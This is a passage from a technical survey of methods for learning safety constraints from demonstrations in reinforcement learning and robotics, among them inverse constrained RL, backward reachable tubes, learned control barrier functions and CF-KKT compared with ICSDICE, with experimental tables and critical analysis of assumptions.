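| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Comparisons based only on safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |
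| Learned reward added with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, first version (Safe-VPL) | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second version (Safe-CPL) | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed nearly all the violations without separate safety labels, but they did not always do better than adding rewards. In a navigation task with hazards, Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.166, compared with 0.101 for the added reward. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the skill methods' average scores changed by less than 0.02, while those of the added reward worsened by at least 0.1.

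Lin and Brown also ran a small test that imitated a language model choosing between responses. One simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another supplied 20%. Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a harm score of 0.24. The skill method reduced the harm score to zero but lowered the reward to 0.75.

All the raters in these experiments were reward functions, so their agreement about safety was built in. The penalty K was 10, but the theorem about ranking safe trajectories first requires K to be more than 32 for the shortest clips, which had 16 steps. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, violations increased but the task reward barely changed, so someone monitoring only the reward would have missed the increase.

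## Neural network constraints from inverse constrained reinforcement learning

The convex hull method works only for limits that are linear in hand-chosen features. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) removes this restriction by training a neural network to score states and actions as allowed or forbidden, so the boundary can take any shape the network can represent. But the learner again needs the demonstrator's reward function, and it must train on the task itself, usually in a simulator.

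### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, a standard model of a task, consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a violation cost for each state and action, and a budget α. (This is separate from the path length or effort that "cost" meant in earlier sections.) The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total violation cost is at most α.

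Suppose entering a wet patch of floor has a violation cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0, the constraint is hard and the agent may never enter the patch. With a budget of 0.2, the constraint is soft and the agent may enter the patch once every five trips.

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given violation cost. ICRL tries to recover that cost from trajectories that such a policy produced.

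### Choosing constraints by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem for small worlds with a finite number of states. They assume that the demonstrator usually prefers better trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. Under a set of constraints C, a permitted trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

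**P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C),**

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories that C permits. A forbidden trajectory has probability zero.

The demonstrations fix the numerator of this fraction, so the most likely C is the one that permits every demonstration and minimizes Z(C). C lowers Z(C) by forbidding the trajectories that an unconstrained demonstrator would have been most likely to take.

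For example, suppose four routes lead to a goal, each through a different cell, and every demonstration takes route C.

| Route | Reward | No constraint | A forbidden | A and B forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 66.5% | – | – |
| B | −3 | 24.5% | 73.0% | – |
| C (demonstrated) | −4 | 9.0% | 26.8% | 99.3% |
| D | −9 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Forbidding A triples the probability of the demonstrated route, and forbidding B as well makes it almost certain. Forbidding D adds less than one percentage point, because the demonstrator would rarely have gone that way anyway. Since even this small gain raises the likelihood, a method that only maximizes likelihood would forbid every state and action missing from the demonstrations.

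Like Shah and colleagues after them, Scobee and Sastry prevent this with a stopping threshold. They list simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. The algorithm adds the best candidate, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. It stops when the next candidate would reduce the gap between the predicted and demonstrated trajectories by no more than the threshold. They measure this gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. In the example, the improvements are about 1.1 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.007 for D, so with the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm would accept A and B and reject D. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that weighs the likelihood against the number of constraints.

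Adding candidates one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after i additions, the algorithm has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i candidates would have removed. This bound is 75% for two candidates and never falls below about 63%.

On a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found forbidden states, actions and features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the agents had almost no reason to make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from earlier walks across the empty floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, and it also marked three free squares.

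Like the grid, this approach scales poorly with dimension because it needs a candidate for every state. It also needs the transition probabilities, and it rules out a limit if even one demonstration breaks it.

### The training loop

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network ζ, which gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings the whole product close to zero. This product takes the place of the yes-or-no test of whether a constraint permits the trajectory. Training then works as follows:

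1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its violation cost, based on 1 − ζ, within a very small budget.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the expert's steps and lower the scores of the policy's steps.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new scores.

In step 1, the algorithm subtracts the violation cost times a multiplier λ from the reward, and increases λ while the policy exceeds the budget.

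Step 3 uses gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. If the network could set each state's score separately, the gradient with respect to the logarithm of that score would equal the expert's average number of visits to the state minus the policy's. Suppose the policy takes a shortcut once in 80% of its runs and the expert never does. The gradient is then −0.8, so the score falls until the next policy switches to its second-best route. The gradient is zero at a state that both visit equally often.

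Because the scores are multiplied, a long trajectory can have a low product even if every step scores close to 1. If each of 500 steps scores 0.99, the product is less than 0.01. Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls scores towards 1, which also makes the network less likely to forbid more than necessary.

Training a new policy in every round takes a long time. Anwar and colleagues therefore reuse each batch of trajectories for several network updates, weighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. They stop reusing a batch when the scores have changed too much for the weights to be reliable. The method performed worse when they removed either the weighting or the stopping rule.

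The loop identifies a forbidden state by training a policy that goes there when the expert doesn't, so learning requires violations, and the first policies commit many. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real arm carrying coffee would have to spill it many times to learn this way. The hit-and-run sampler also needs trajectories that break the constraint, but it only has to calculate them. Anwar and colleagues note that even a simulator is hard to build for some systems, such as industrial plants, and propose learning from logged data alone, which later offline versions do.

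The probability formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) uses a similar loop for soft constraints, which the 2020 method doesn't cover.

### From a grid to a robot with 113 state dimensions

Anwar and colleagues first tested their method on a small track where an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile. The designer wanted the agent to drive laps, but an agent that knew only the reward stepped back and forth on one tile, which earned more. The method learned from a demonstration of driving laps that stepping back and forth was not allowed.

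The larger tests used two simulated robots that earned reward for distance travelled. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 18 state dimensions, and Ant, a four-legged walker, has 113. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so Anwar and colleagues forbade every position below −3 on one axis. The network learned from 10 expert trajectories for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

The trained agents matched the expert's reward and safety. So did agents trained with an imitation method modified to add the logarithm of the network's score to the reward. A simple classifier, trained to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an agent that ignored the constraint, did much worse.

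Only the ICRL constraint was useful on other robots. Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a point-like robot that had to move in a circle. For the point-like robot, they retrained the networks on only the Ant's horizontal position, because the rest of the Ant's state has no counterpart on that robot. Both robots reached expert-level performance with the ICRL constraint. With the other two constraints, the robots never broke the limit but earned less reward than agents that ignored it, probably because those constraints were too restrictive.

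The task was easier than its 113 dimensions suggest, because the true constraint is a threshold on one coordinate. A learner that knew this form and the coordinate would only have had to find the threshold. Working out which coordinate mattered was a real achievement for the network, but the test doesn't show that it could learn a complicated boundary in 113 dimensions.

### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on their own tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a shared set of tests with five simulated robots and a highway. The highway tests replay other drivers' movements from recordings of German motorways, and the car must either stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 m from other vehicles. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers respect,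 so Liu and colleagues trained their own expert agents under the chosen constraints.

"Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares four methods. The first adds the network's score to the reward, the second uses a classifier, and the third is the maximum-entropy loop of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth is the paper's own method, VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over each score and makes the agent satisfy every constraint sampled from it. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the agent broke the true constraint.

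| Test | Added to reward | Classifier | Maximum entropy | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

VICRL has the lowest average, 23%, but no method is reliably safe. Adding the score to the reward gives the fewest violations on the highway, but the resulting car drives very badly. Its average reward before any violation was −19.3 in the speed test and −17.0 in the distance test, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

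The 40% violation rate for HalfCheetah counts every run that breaks the limit, even briefly. It looks worse than Anwar and colleagues' own results, but they measured violations per time step, so a brief violation hardly affects their average.

Liu and colleagues also made the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations. All methods became less safe as this share rose. The maximum-entropy loop was the most robust, but it too got much worse at 80%. Small random disturbances to the robots' motion did little harm, and sometimes reduced violations by making the learned constraint stricter.

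As in the earlier tests, each constraint limits a single quantity, such as position or speed. A violation rate of 31% for a speed limit, with 76 observed quantities, is poor compared with the exact limits that the 2019 box method recovered. However, that method was given the form of the constraint and didn't have to learn to drive.

### Why one task forbids too much

Suppose a kitchen robot learns what it must not do from recordings of someone making toast. The person never breaks a plate and never opens the dishwasher. A rule against opening the dishwasher fits the recordings as well as a rule against breaking plates, but it would stop the robot from washing up.

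*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why the learned constraint tends to forbid safe states as well as dangerous ones. Most versions of the training loop encourage the policy to act somewhat randomly, so it visits every reachable state with some probability. Lowering the score of any state that the policy visits and the expert doesn't improves the network's training objective, whether or not the state is dangerous. A large enough network can therefore forbid everything the expert didn't do. This may do no harm on the original task, but it can ruin performance on a new one.

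Their remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks that share the same dynamics and the same safety rule but have different rewards. Recordings of someone washing up show that opening the dishwasher is safe, so the learner can no longer forbid it. The algorithm has three parts:

1. Keep only the candidate constraints that the experts satisfy on every task.
2. For each task, train the best policy that satisfies the current constraint.
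3. Choose the constraint that best separates all these policies from all the experts, and return to step 2.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a game between the policies and the constraint. For the single-task version, they prove that at least one of the constraints produced during training leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The amount by which this policy violates the constraint more than the expert does shrinks towards zero as training continues. The result holds even if the expert is not optimal.

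The theorem assumes that the true constraint belongs to the family the learner searches and that each round finds the best policy exactly. It bounds the total violation cost on the training task. It doesn't certify any individual state as safe, so a planner can't use it like a guaranteed safe region.

Recovering the constraint itself takes much more data. Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrations determine it, up to scale, if there are as many suitably different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs and each expert reaches the limit the constraint sets. For a grid with 400 cells and four actions, this condition would require 1,600 experts. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is a "red herring" on realistic problems and that the aim should be safe, effective behaviour. Chou and colleagues instead focus on the constraint, with methods that certify part of it and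 leave planning until later.

In simulated control tasks, Kim and colleagues recovered the true constraint in some cases when they restricted the family of possible constraints. When they used deep networks, which are harder to interpret, the agents still matched the experts' safety and reward. Learning from several tasks allowed the method to identify constraints that a single-task learner would struggle to find. However, the tasks help only with the parts of the environment that their demonstrations reach. If neither making toast nor washing up involves the oven, the learner still can't tell whether the oven is forbidden.

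### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with perfect coverage, the learned set may not be the one the expert had in mind. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. At 8 m from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. A safe driver is never in that state, so the learner can't use the driver's demonstrations to distinguish it from a collision.

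The failure set contains the states in which the system has already failed, such as touching the wall. The backward reachable tube contains these states and all those from which failure is unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that ideal constraint learning recovers the tube. They first show that demonstrations can't distinguish the two sets:

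1. An expert who never fails also never enters the tube, because failure would follow.
2. An expert who never enters the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.
3. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best policies under one are the best under the other.

They then show which of the two sets the training loop selects. In the first round, the learner has no constraint, and its randomness takes it to every state some of the time. The best classifier between its states and the expert's gives each state s the value

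**c(s) = ln(learner's visit frequency / expert's visit frequency).**

If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, c is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the expert never visits the state, c is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. The expert never enters the tube, so every state in the tube is forbidden. These are the only forbidden states if the expert visits each state outside the tube at least occasionally.

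The last condition is hard to meet because it requires demonstrations that cover the whole safe region. Qadri and colleagues point out that several tasks together can come closer to full coverage than one task can. Where coverage is incomplete, the same formula also forbids safe states that no expert visited.

Qadri and colleagues define the tube using the worst possible disturbance, such as wind that always pushes the car towards the wall, and in their proof they treat failure as certain from every state in the tube. But in milder wind, an expert could pass through part of the tube unharmed, so the learned set would be smaller than the tube.

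#### The experiment with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. An agile version could change its speed and turn about twice as sharply as a less agile one, and both faced disturbances. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm.

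They also computed the true tubes with a standard numerical solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. The less agile car had the larger tube. The learned sets resembled the tubes, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to regions that too few demonstrations covered. According to its caption, their accuracy plot compares the learned sets with the failure set instead of the tube, so the similar shapes are clearer evidence that the learned sets match the tubes.

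For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference because they often used agile systems.

#### Moving the constraint to another car

The stopping distance in the earlier example depends on the brakes. At 10 m/s, a car that slows by only 2.5 m/s every second needs 20 m to stop. There are two ways to transfer the constraint between this car and the one that needs 10 m:

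- **From weak brakes to strong brakes.** The learned set forbids travelling at 10 m/s within 20 m of the wall. The better car could safely get twice as close, so the constraint makes it too cautious.
- **From strong brakes to weak brakes.** The learned set allows travelling at 10 m/s at a distance of 15 m. The car with weak brakes would hit the wall from there at 5 m/s.

The second case is dangerous if the learned set is used to check one state at a time. Qadri and colleagues instead consider a planner that optimises whole trajectories for the new car. Every path from 15 m eventually enters the forbidden set, so this planner would start braking at 20 m. They warn that transfer to a less agile system can still make the planner too cautious if the learned set is larger than the failure set. That doesn't happen in this braking example, because a car that starts braking at 20 m stays outside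 the other car's forbidden set all the way to the wall.

A trajectory that passes through a doomed state, from which failure is unavoidable, also passes through a failure state, and no demonstration has visited either. The data therefore don't show which state made the trajectory unsafe. The neural network has to score both states, and it forbids both. Chou and colleagues' 2018 grid method avoids this problem by leaving both undecided, and they report that it generalises across system dynamics.

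The choice of constraint space can also help. If the network received only the car's distance from the wall, not its speed, a demonstration of slow parking 1 m from the wall would show that this distance is safe. The learned set would then shrink towards the wall, which is the same for every car. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics. They also propose learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With the two cars, this would leave the 10 m limit, and adding cars with better brakes would reduce it further.

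### Safety filters from learned constraints

Learning the tube is an advantage if the constraint will be used on the system that produced the demonstrations. A safety filter needs a region in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely, and everything outside the tube is the largest such region.

A control barrier function B is one way to build such a filter. B is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary, and at every state some available control must keep B from falling too fast. For example, let B be a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres, and require that its rate of fall in metres per second never exceed its current value. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, but at no more than 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, so it never reaches the obstacle. The filter replaces the action that an ordinary controller proposes with the closest action that meets this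 condition.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a neural network to represent B. This normally requires states labelled safe or unsafe, which they get from a learned constraint:

1. Simulate trajectories with a reference controller that ignores safety.
2. Label each state as unsafe if the learned constraint's value exceeds a threshold, and as safe otherwise.
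3. Train B on these labels.
4. Run the controller with B as a filter, compare the resulting states with the expert's, and update the constraint.
5. Repeat from step 1.

The filtered controller replaces the policy in the ICRL loop, so the method doesn't have to train a new policy by reinforcement learning in every round, but it does need equations for the dynamics. To save time in their main experiments, Yang and Sibai searched a grid of possible controls during the early rounds and trained B only in the last round.

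They compared the filter with one trained on the same simulated trajectories but with the true labels. In the table, each pair gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another failure, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | State dimensions | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
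| Car | 3 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai's description of the results as comparable to those with true labels is fair for the first three systems but not for the quadrotor, which hit the ground more than ten times as often. Part of the gap came from the shortcut with the grid of controls. When they trained B in every round instead, collisions fell to 9.3%, and training took 25% longer. Two earlier methods, which build their labels from the demonstrations without using the reference controller, did far worse, with quadrotor collision rates of 65.7% and 75.0%.

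The results also depend heavily on the threshold in step 2, and a poor choice can make the filter much less safe. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend trying several values on validation data. But if the values are compared by number of collisions, this requires recognising a collision, which may be difficult when the unsafe states are unknown.

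A true barrier function guarantees that the system stays in the safe region. A neural barrier function B lacks this guarantee because training enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, and only through a penalty. The labels may also be wrong, in which case even a perfectly trained B would keep the system in the wrong region.

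## Neural network constraints without unsafe data

Online ICRL finds forbidden states by training policies that enter them. The KKT method needs no violations, but the user must supply equations for the dynamics and a family of shapes for the constraint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu try to remove all three requirements. They train a neural network on recordings of the expert to predict the next state from the current state and control, and use it in place of the true dynamics.

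If the constraint's form is known, a mixed-integer program then finds its unknown parameters. If it isn't, a second neural network represents the constraint. This network learns from the KKT conditions and from simulated deviations from the expert's behavior that would have earned more reward. This method is called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT). Both methods require the expert's reward function. As in the KKT section, the constraint function c is positive at unsafe states and at most zero at safe ones.

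### A known shape with learned dynamics

The first approach uses the earlier KKT program with the learned network inserted into the stationarity condition. Since the network is never exact, the program minimises the squared error in stationarity, but it still strictly enforces feasibility, non-negative multipliers and complementary slackness.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested it on four simulated systems, each with one expert trajectory and one unknown number θ. HalfCheetah and Ant had to stay at or above a position θ. The other two had to avoid a ball with a known centre and an unknown squared radius θ.

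| System | True θ | Learned θ |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| Ant | −3.0 | −2.05 |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |

These numbers depend more on the recordings than on the learned dynamics. Feasibility requires θ to be no higher than the lowest recorded position. If any multiplier is positive, complementary slackness makes θ equal to the position at that step, which must then be the lowest one. The dynamics therefore matter only for deciding whether the limit influenced the expert.

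The estimate of −2.05 implies that the recorded ant never came within 0.95 units of the true limit. Zhang, Chou and Chiu link this error to a poor fit between the ant's recording and the KKT conditions. The case resembles that of the cautious demonstrator who stops at 1.9 when the limit is 2. The other errors are also cautious, as any error must be when the expert is safe and the program finds an active limit.

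A proposition in the paper bounds how much θ changes when the weights of the dynamics network change slightly, but its conditions don't hold here. It requires a network with four continuous derivatives, whereas the paper's networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also requires an invertible matrix, but the program states complementary slackness both as inequalities and as a product equal to zero, and this redundancy makes the matrix singular. Even a corrected version would compare one learned network with another, not with the true dynamics.

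### Optimality one step at a time

When the shape is unknown, the constraint network has to learn from the KKT conditions by gradient descent. The full conditions link each time step to the next, because changing one state changes all the later ones. Training on them was unstable. The loss became infinite or undefined on two of the five robot tasks, and the robots' reward collapsed on the other three.

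Zhang, Chou and Chiu therefore apply the conditions to each transition separately. They penalise errors in stationarity, positive values of c at expert states, and errors in complementary slackness. A fourth penalty, on the size of c, discourages the network from placing every expert state deep inside the safe set. They set the constraint's multiplier to 100 times a sigmoid of c instead of solving for it, so the multiplier is 50 on the boundary and about 0.7 where c = −5.

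Separating the steps changes the meaning of stationarity. Suppose a cart starts at 0 and makes one move u. Its loss is (x − 3)² at each of its two positions x, plus u² for the move. With no constraint, the best move is 1.5, and the full KKT conditions hold. The separate version also requires the slopes to balance at the starting position, as if the cart had chosen it. The slope there is −9, which only a constraint could cancel, and this problem has none. An optimal expert can therefore fail the separate conditions, so they can guide training but can't be used to test optimality.

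### Simulating deviations that earn more

CF-KKT looks for the unsafe set by simulating deviations from the expert's safe recordings:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's controls to produce 64 altered sequences.
3. Starting from the same state, use the learned dynamics to predict where each altered sequence leads, and where the expert's own controls lead.
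4. Add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the window.
5. Keep each altered sequence whose total is higher than the expert's.
6. Train the constraint network until the average of c over each kept sequence exceeds a positive margin.

The estimate in step 4 comes from a third network, trained to predict the expert's remaining reward from its current state. Without this estimate, a reckless start would look like an improvement. Suppose a runner earns a reward of 10 during the window and 40 afterwards. If it lunged instead, it would earn 13 during the window but end up off balance and earn only 20 afterwards, so its total reward would fall from 50 to 33.

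### Why a better deviation must break the constraint

The lemma behind step 5 extends the 2018 argument about lower-cost trajectories. The 2018 sampler could keep both ends of a segment fixed, which left the rest of the trajectory unchanged. Here the deviation may end anywhere, so the lemma must also cover the part of the trajectory after the deviation.

Let V*(x) be the most reward that anyone could earn from state x in the remaining time without breaking the constraint. If every continuation breaks it, V*(x) is −∞. For H controls that start from an expert state and lead through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_H, define the score

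**J(u) = r(x₀, u₀) + γ·r(x₁, u₁) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(x_(H−1), u_(H−1)) + γ^H·V*(x_H).**

The lemma applies to an expert whose whole trajectory is globally optimal. If an altered sequence scores higher than the expert's own controls, it must break the constraint at one or more of its H steps. The proof is short:

1. From the start of the window, no safe trajectory earns more than the expert's. Otherwise the expert could have switched to it there and improved the whole trajectory. The expert's score is therefore R, the largest safe reward available from that state.
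2. Suppose the altered sequence obeys the constraint at all H steps.
3. If no safe continuation exists from x_H, its score is −∞, which can't exceed R.
4. If one does exist, following the altered controls and then the best safe continuation gives a completely safe trajectory. It earns J(u), so J(u) is at most R.
5. Both cases contradict the assumption that the altered sequence scores higher, so at least one of its H steps must be unsafe.

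Step 4 works only because V* obeys the constraint. If the value after the window allowed violations, a deviation might score higher because of a violation at step 30, even if all 24 steps in the window were safe. The value is −∞ in states like that of the car that is 8 m from a wall but can no longer stop. A deviation that ends in such a state without having hit anything scores −∞, so the learner would not count it as a violation.

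### Which assumptions fail

Zhang, Chou and Chiu describe the lemma's assumptions as sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly. Several fail in their own tests.

The paper presents the method as working with locally optimal demonstrations, but the lemma needs global optimality. In the maze tests, the expert follows the shortest path on a grid, with a standard controller steering it along the route, but the reward depends on the distance to the goal at every step and on the control effort. Nothing ensures that the controller earns the most reward possible, so a deviation that only speeds up could be safe and earn more reward. Unlike the 2018 method, CF-KKT makes no allowance for inefficient demonstrators, and it keeps any deviation that scores even slightly higher.

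The learned dynamics are also weakest where the method relies on them most. For the robots, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while each control must lie between −1 and 1. If the expert's control is 0, about 62% of the altered controls end up at −1 or 1. The dynamics network was trained only on the expert's transitions, so it must extrapolate. The value network has the same problem and can't be expected to identify a state from which failure is unavoidable.

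Finally, the lemma implies only that at least one step in the window is unsafe, but training raises the average of c over the whole window. This can also push safe steps towards the unsafe side.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu compared the kept deviations with the true limits, which the learner never receives. Across five robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the kept deviations contained an unsafe state, and 75% to 100% of the states in them were unsafe, so averaging does less harm than the lemma alone would suggest.

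However, this check applies the true limits to states that the learned dynamics predicted, so it doesn't show that a real robot would reach them. For HalfCheetah, no kept deviation was past the limit after one step, yet 87% of all the predicted states were. Nearly all of these deviations must have crossed the limit within about three steps, so either they began right beside it or the network predicted sudden jumps. The check also compares the kept deviations with recordings of other policies, rather than with the deviations that the learner rejected. Because the controls are so extreme, the rejected deviations may break the limits almost as often, and comparing rewards would then add little.

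### ICSDICE and the data each method receives

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced the main competing method, ICSDICE, which also learns from a fixed dataset and is meant for settings where collecting more data is dangerous or expensive. It works with visit distributions, which describe how often a policy takes each action in each state. A superior distribution yields more reward than the expert's, so by the same argument as before, it must include at least one forbidden state-action pair.

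*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains that the method finds such distributions by searching for high reward while penalising departures from the recorded data. It then assigns a violation cost to at least one state and action in each superior distribution that the expert never visited. Because the penalty keeps the search close to the recorded data, that data must already contain forbidden behaviour. The survey adds that results are unstable and depend heavily on the settings and on the mix of expert, violating and merely inefficient trajectories.

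In the robot tests, every method receives about 50,000 expert transitions. ICSDICE and two imitation methods, SMODICE and IQ-Learn, also receive 200,000 transitions from other policies, 23% to 74% of which break the limit, depending on the task. The CF-KKT constraint network is not given this extra data, but it uses the reward formula and its slopes, whereas ICSDICE uses only the rewards recorded in the data.

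To measure safety, Zhang, Chou and Chiu delete the transitions that each learned constraint marks as unsafe and train a policy on the rest, including what remains of the 200,000. They do this for CF-KKT as well, so that its policies are comparable with those from ICSDICE. The experiments therefore show that CF-KKT can learn a constraint from safe data and use it to filter a mixed dataset, but not that it can produce a safe policy from safe data alone.

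In the known-shape tests, ICSDICE also received the form of the position limit. It estimated the limit at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which forbids a 1.77-unit range of safe positions, and at −3.99 for Ant, which permits positions almost one unit beyond the true limit.

### Four mazes

In the maze tests, a point with momentum must reach a goal while avoiding an unknown region. The state has four dimensions, but the constraint depends only on the two position coordinates. CF-KKT gets about 30,000 safe transitions per maze, and the other methods get another 7,000 that may include violations.

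Zhang, Chou and Chiu measured the intersection over union (IoU) between the learned and true unsafe regions. They then planned routes around each learned region from 20 starting points and calculated the share of time steps the vehicle spent in the true unsafe region.

| Maze | IoU, ICSDICE | IoU, CF-KKT | Unsafe steps, ICSDICE | Unsafe steps, CF-KKT | Unsafe steps, true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
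| Obstacle | 0.276 | 0.590 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.600 | 0.724 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.428 | 0.815 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | about 0.40 | 0.698 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The mean IoU was 0.707 for CF-KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. Even a planner with the true map broke the constraint in three mazes, because the vehicle cut corners while following its route. That planner never broke the constraint on Disk, so the 8.0% unsafe share there comes from errors in the learned region. The results also varied a lot between random seeds, and the standard deviation of CF-KKT's unsafe share was larger than its mean for Obstacle and Wide.

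The IoU scores don't measure how well a method estimates the size of the unsafe region. For every method, the test marks the 15% of grid points with the highest values of c as unsafe, whatever those values are. A network that classified the entire maze as safe would still have 15% of the points marked unsafe, and it could score well if it ranked the points correctly. The fixed share also limits the best possible score. If the true unsafe region covered 10% of the grid, even a perfect ranking would have an IoU of 10/15, or 0.67.

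CF-KKT could score 0.815 on Disk only if the true region covers between about 12% and 18% of the grid, so the fixed share was close to correct there. All the methods benefited from this choice, so the scores are better for comparing the methods than for judging how well each would do in an unfamiliar maze, where a learner wouldn't know what share to use.

### Five robot tasks

In the larger tests, the robots earn reward mainly for moving fast, and their states have 11 to 27 dimensions. The paper calls two different tasks BlockedAnt, the joint-speed version of Ant and the position limit in the known-shape test. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode over ten random seeds.

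| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction | CF-KKT's return against ICSDICE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% | 10% lower |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% | 8% higher |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% | 8% higher |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% | lower |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% | lower |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. The HalfCheetah difference could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 58.9 for ICSDICE and 48.9 for CF-KKT. The differences for the joint-speed Ant and the Hopper are much clearer.

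Counting violations per episode also makes a robot that falls over early look safer, because the episode then ends. Walker earns about 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed. CF-KKT's average return was 410, so Walker lasted at most about 410 steps on average, assuming it moved forwards. The 74.3 unsafe steps would then be at least 18% of the total, not 7%. SMODICE had only 37.6 unsafe steps on this task, but its return was much lower.

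### Removing half of the training signal

Zhang, Chou and Chiu also trained the constraint network once with only the KKT penalties and once with only the deviations. They measured the share of the 200,000 extra transitions that each version classified as safe. The last column gives the full method's AUC, the probability that a random unsafe state gets a higher value of c than a random safe one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

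| Task | Truly safe | KKT only | Deviations only | Both | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% | 0.83 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% | 0.99 |
| Walker | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% | 0.71 |

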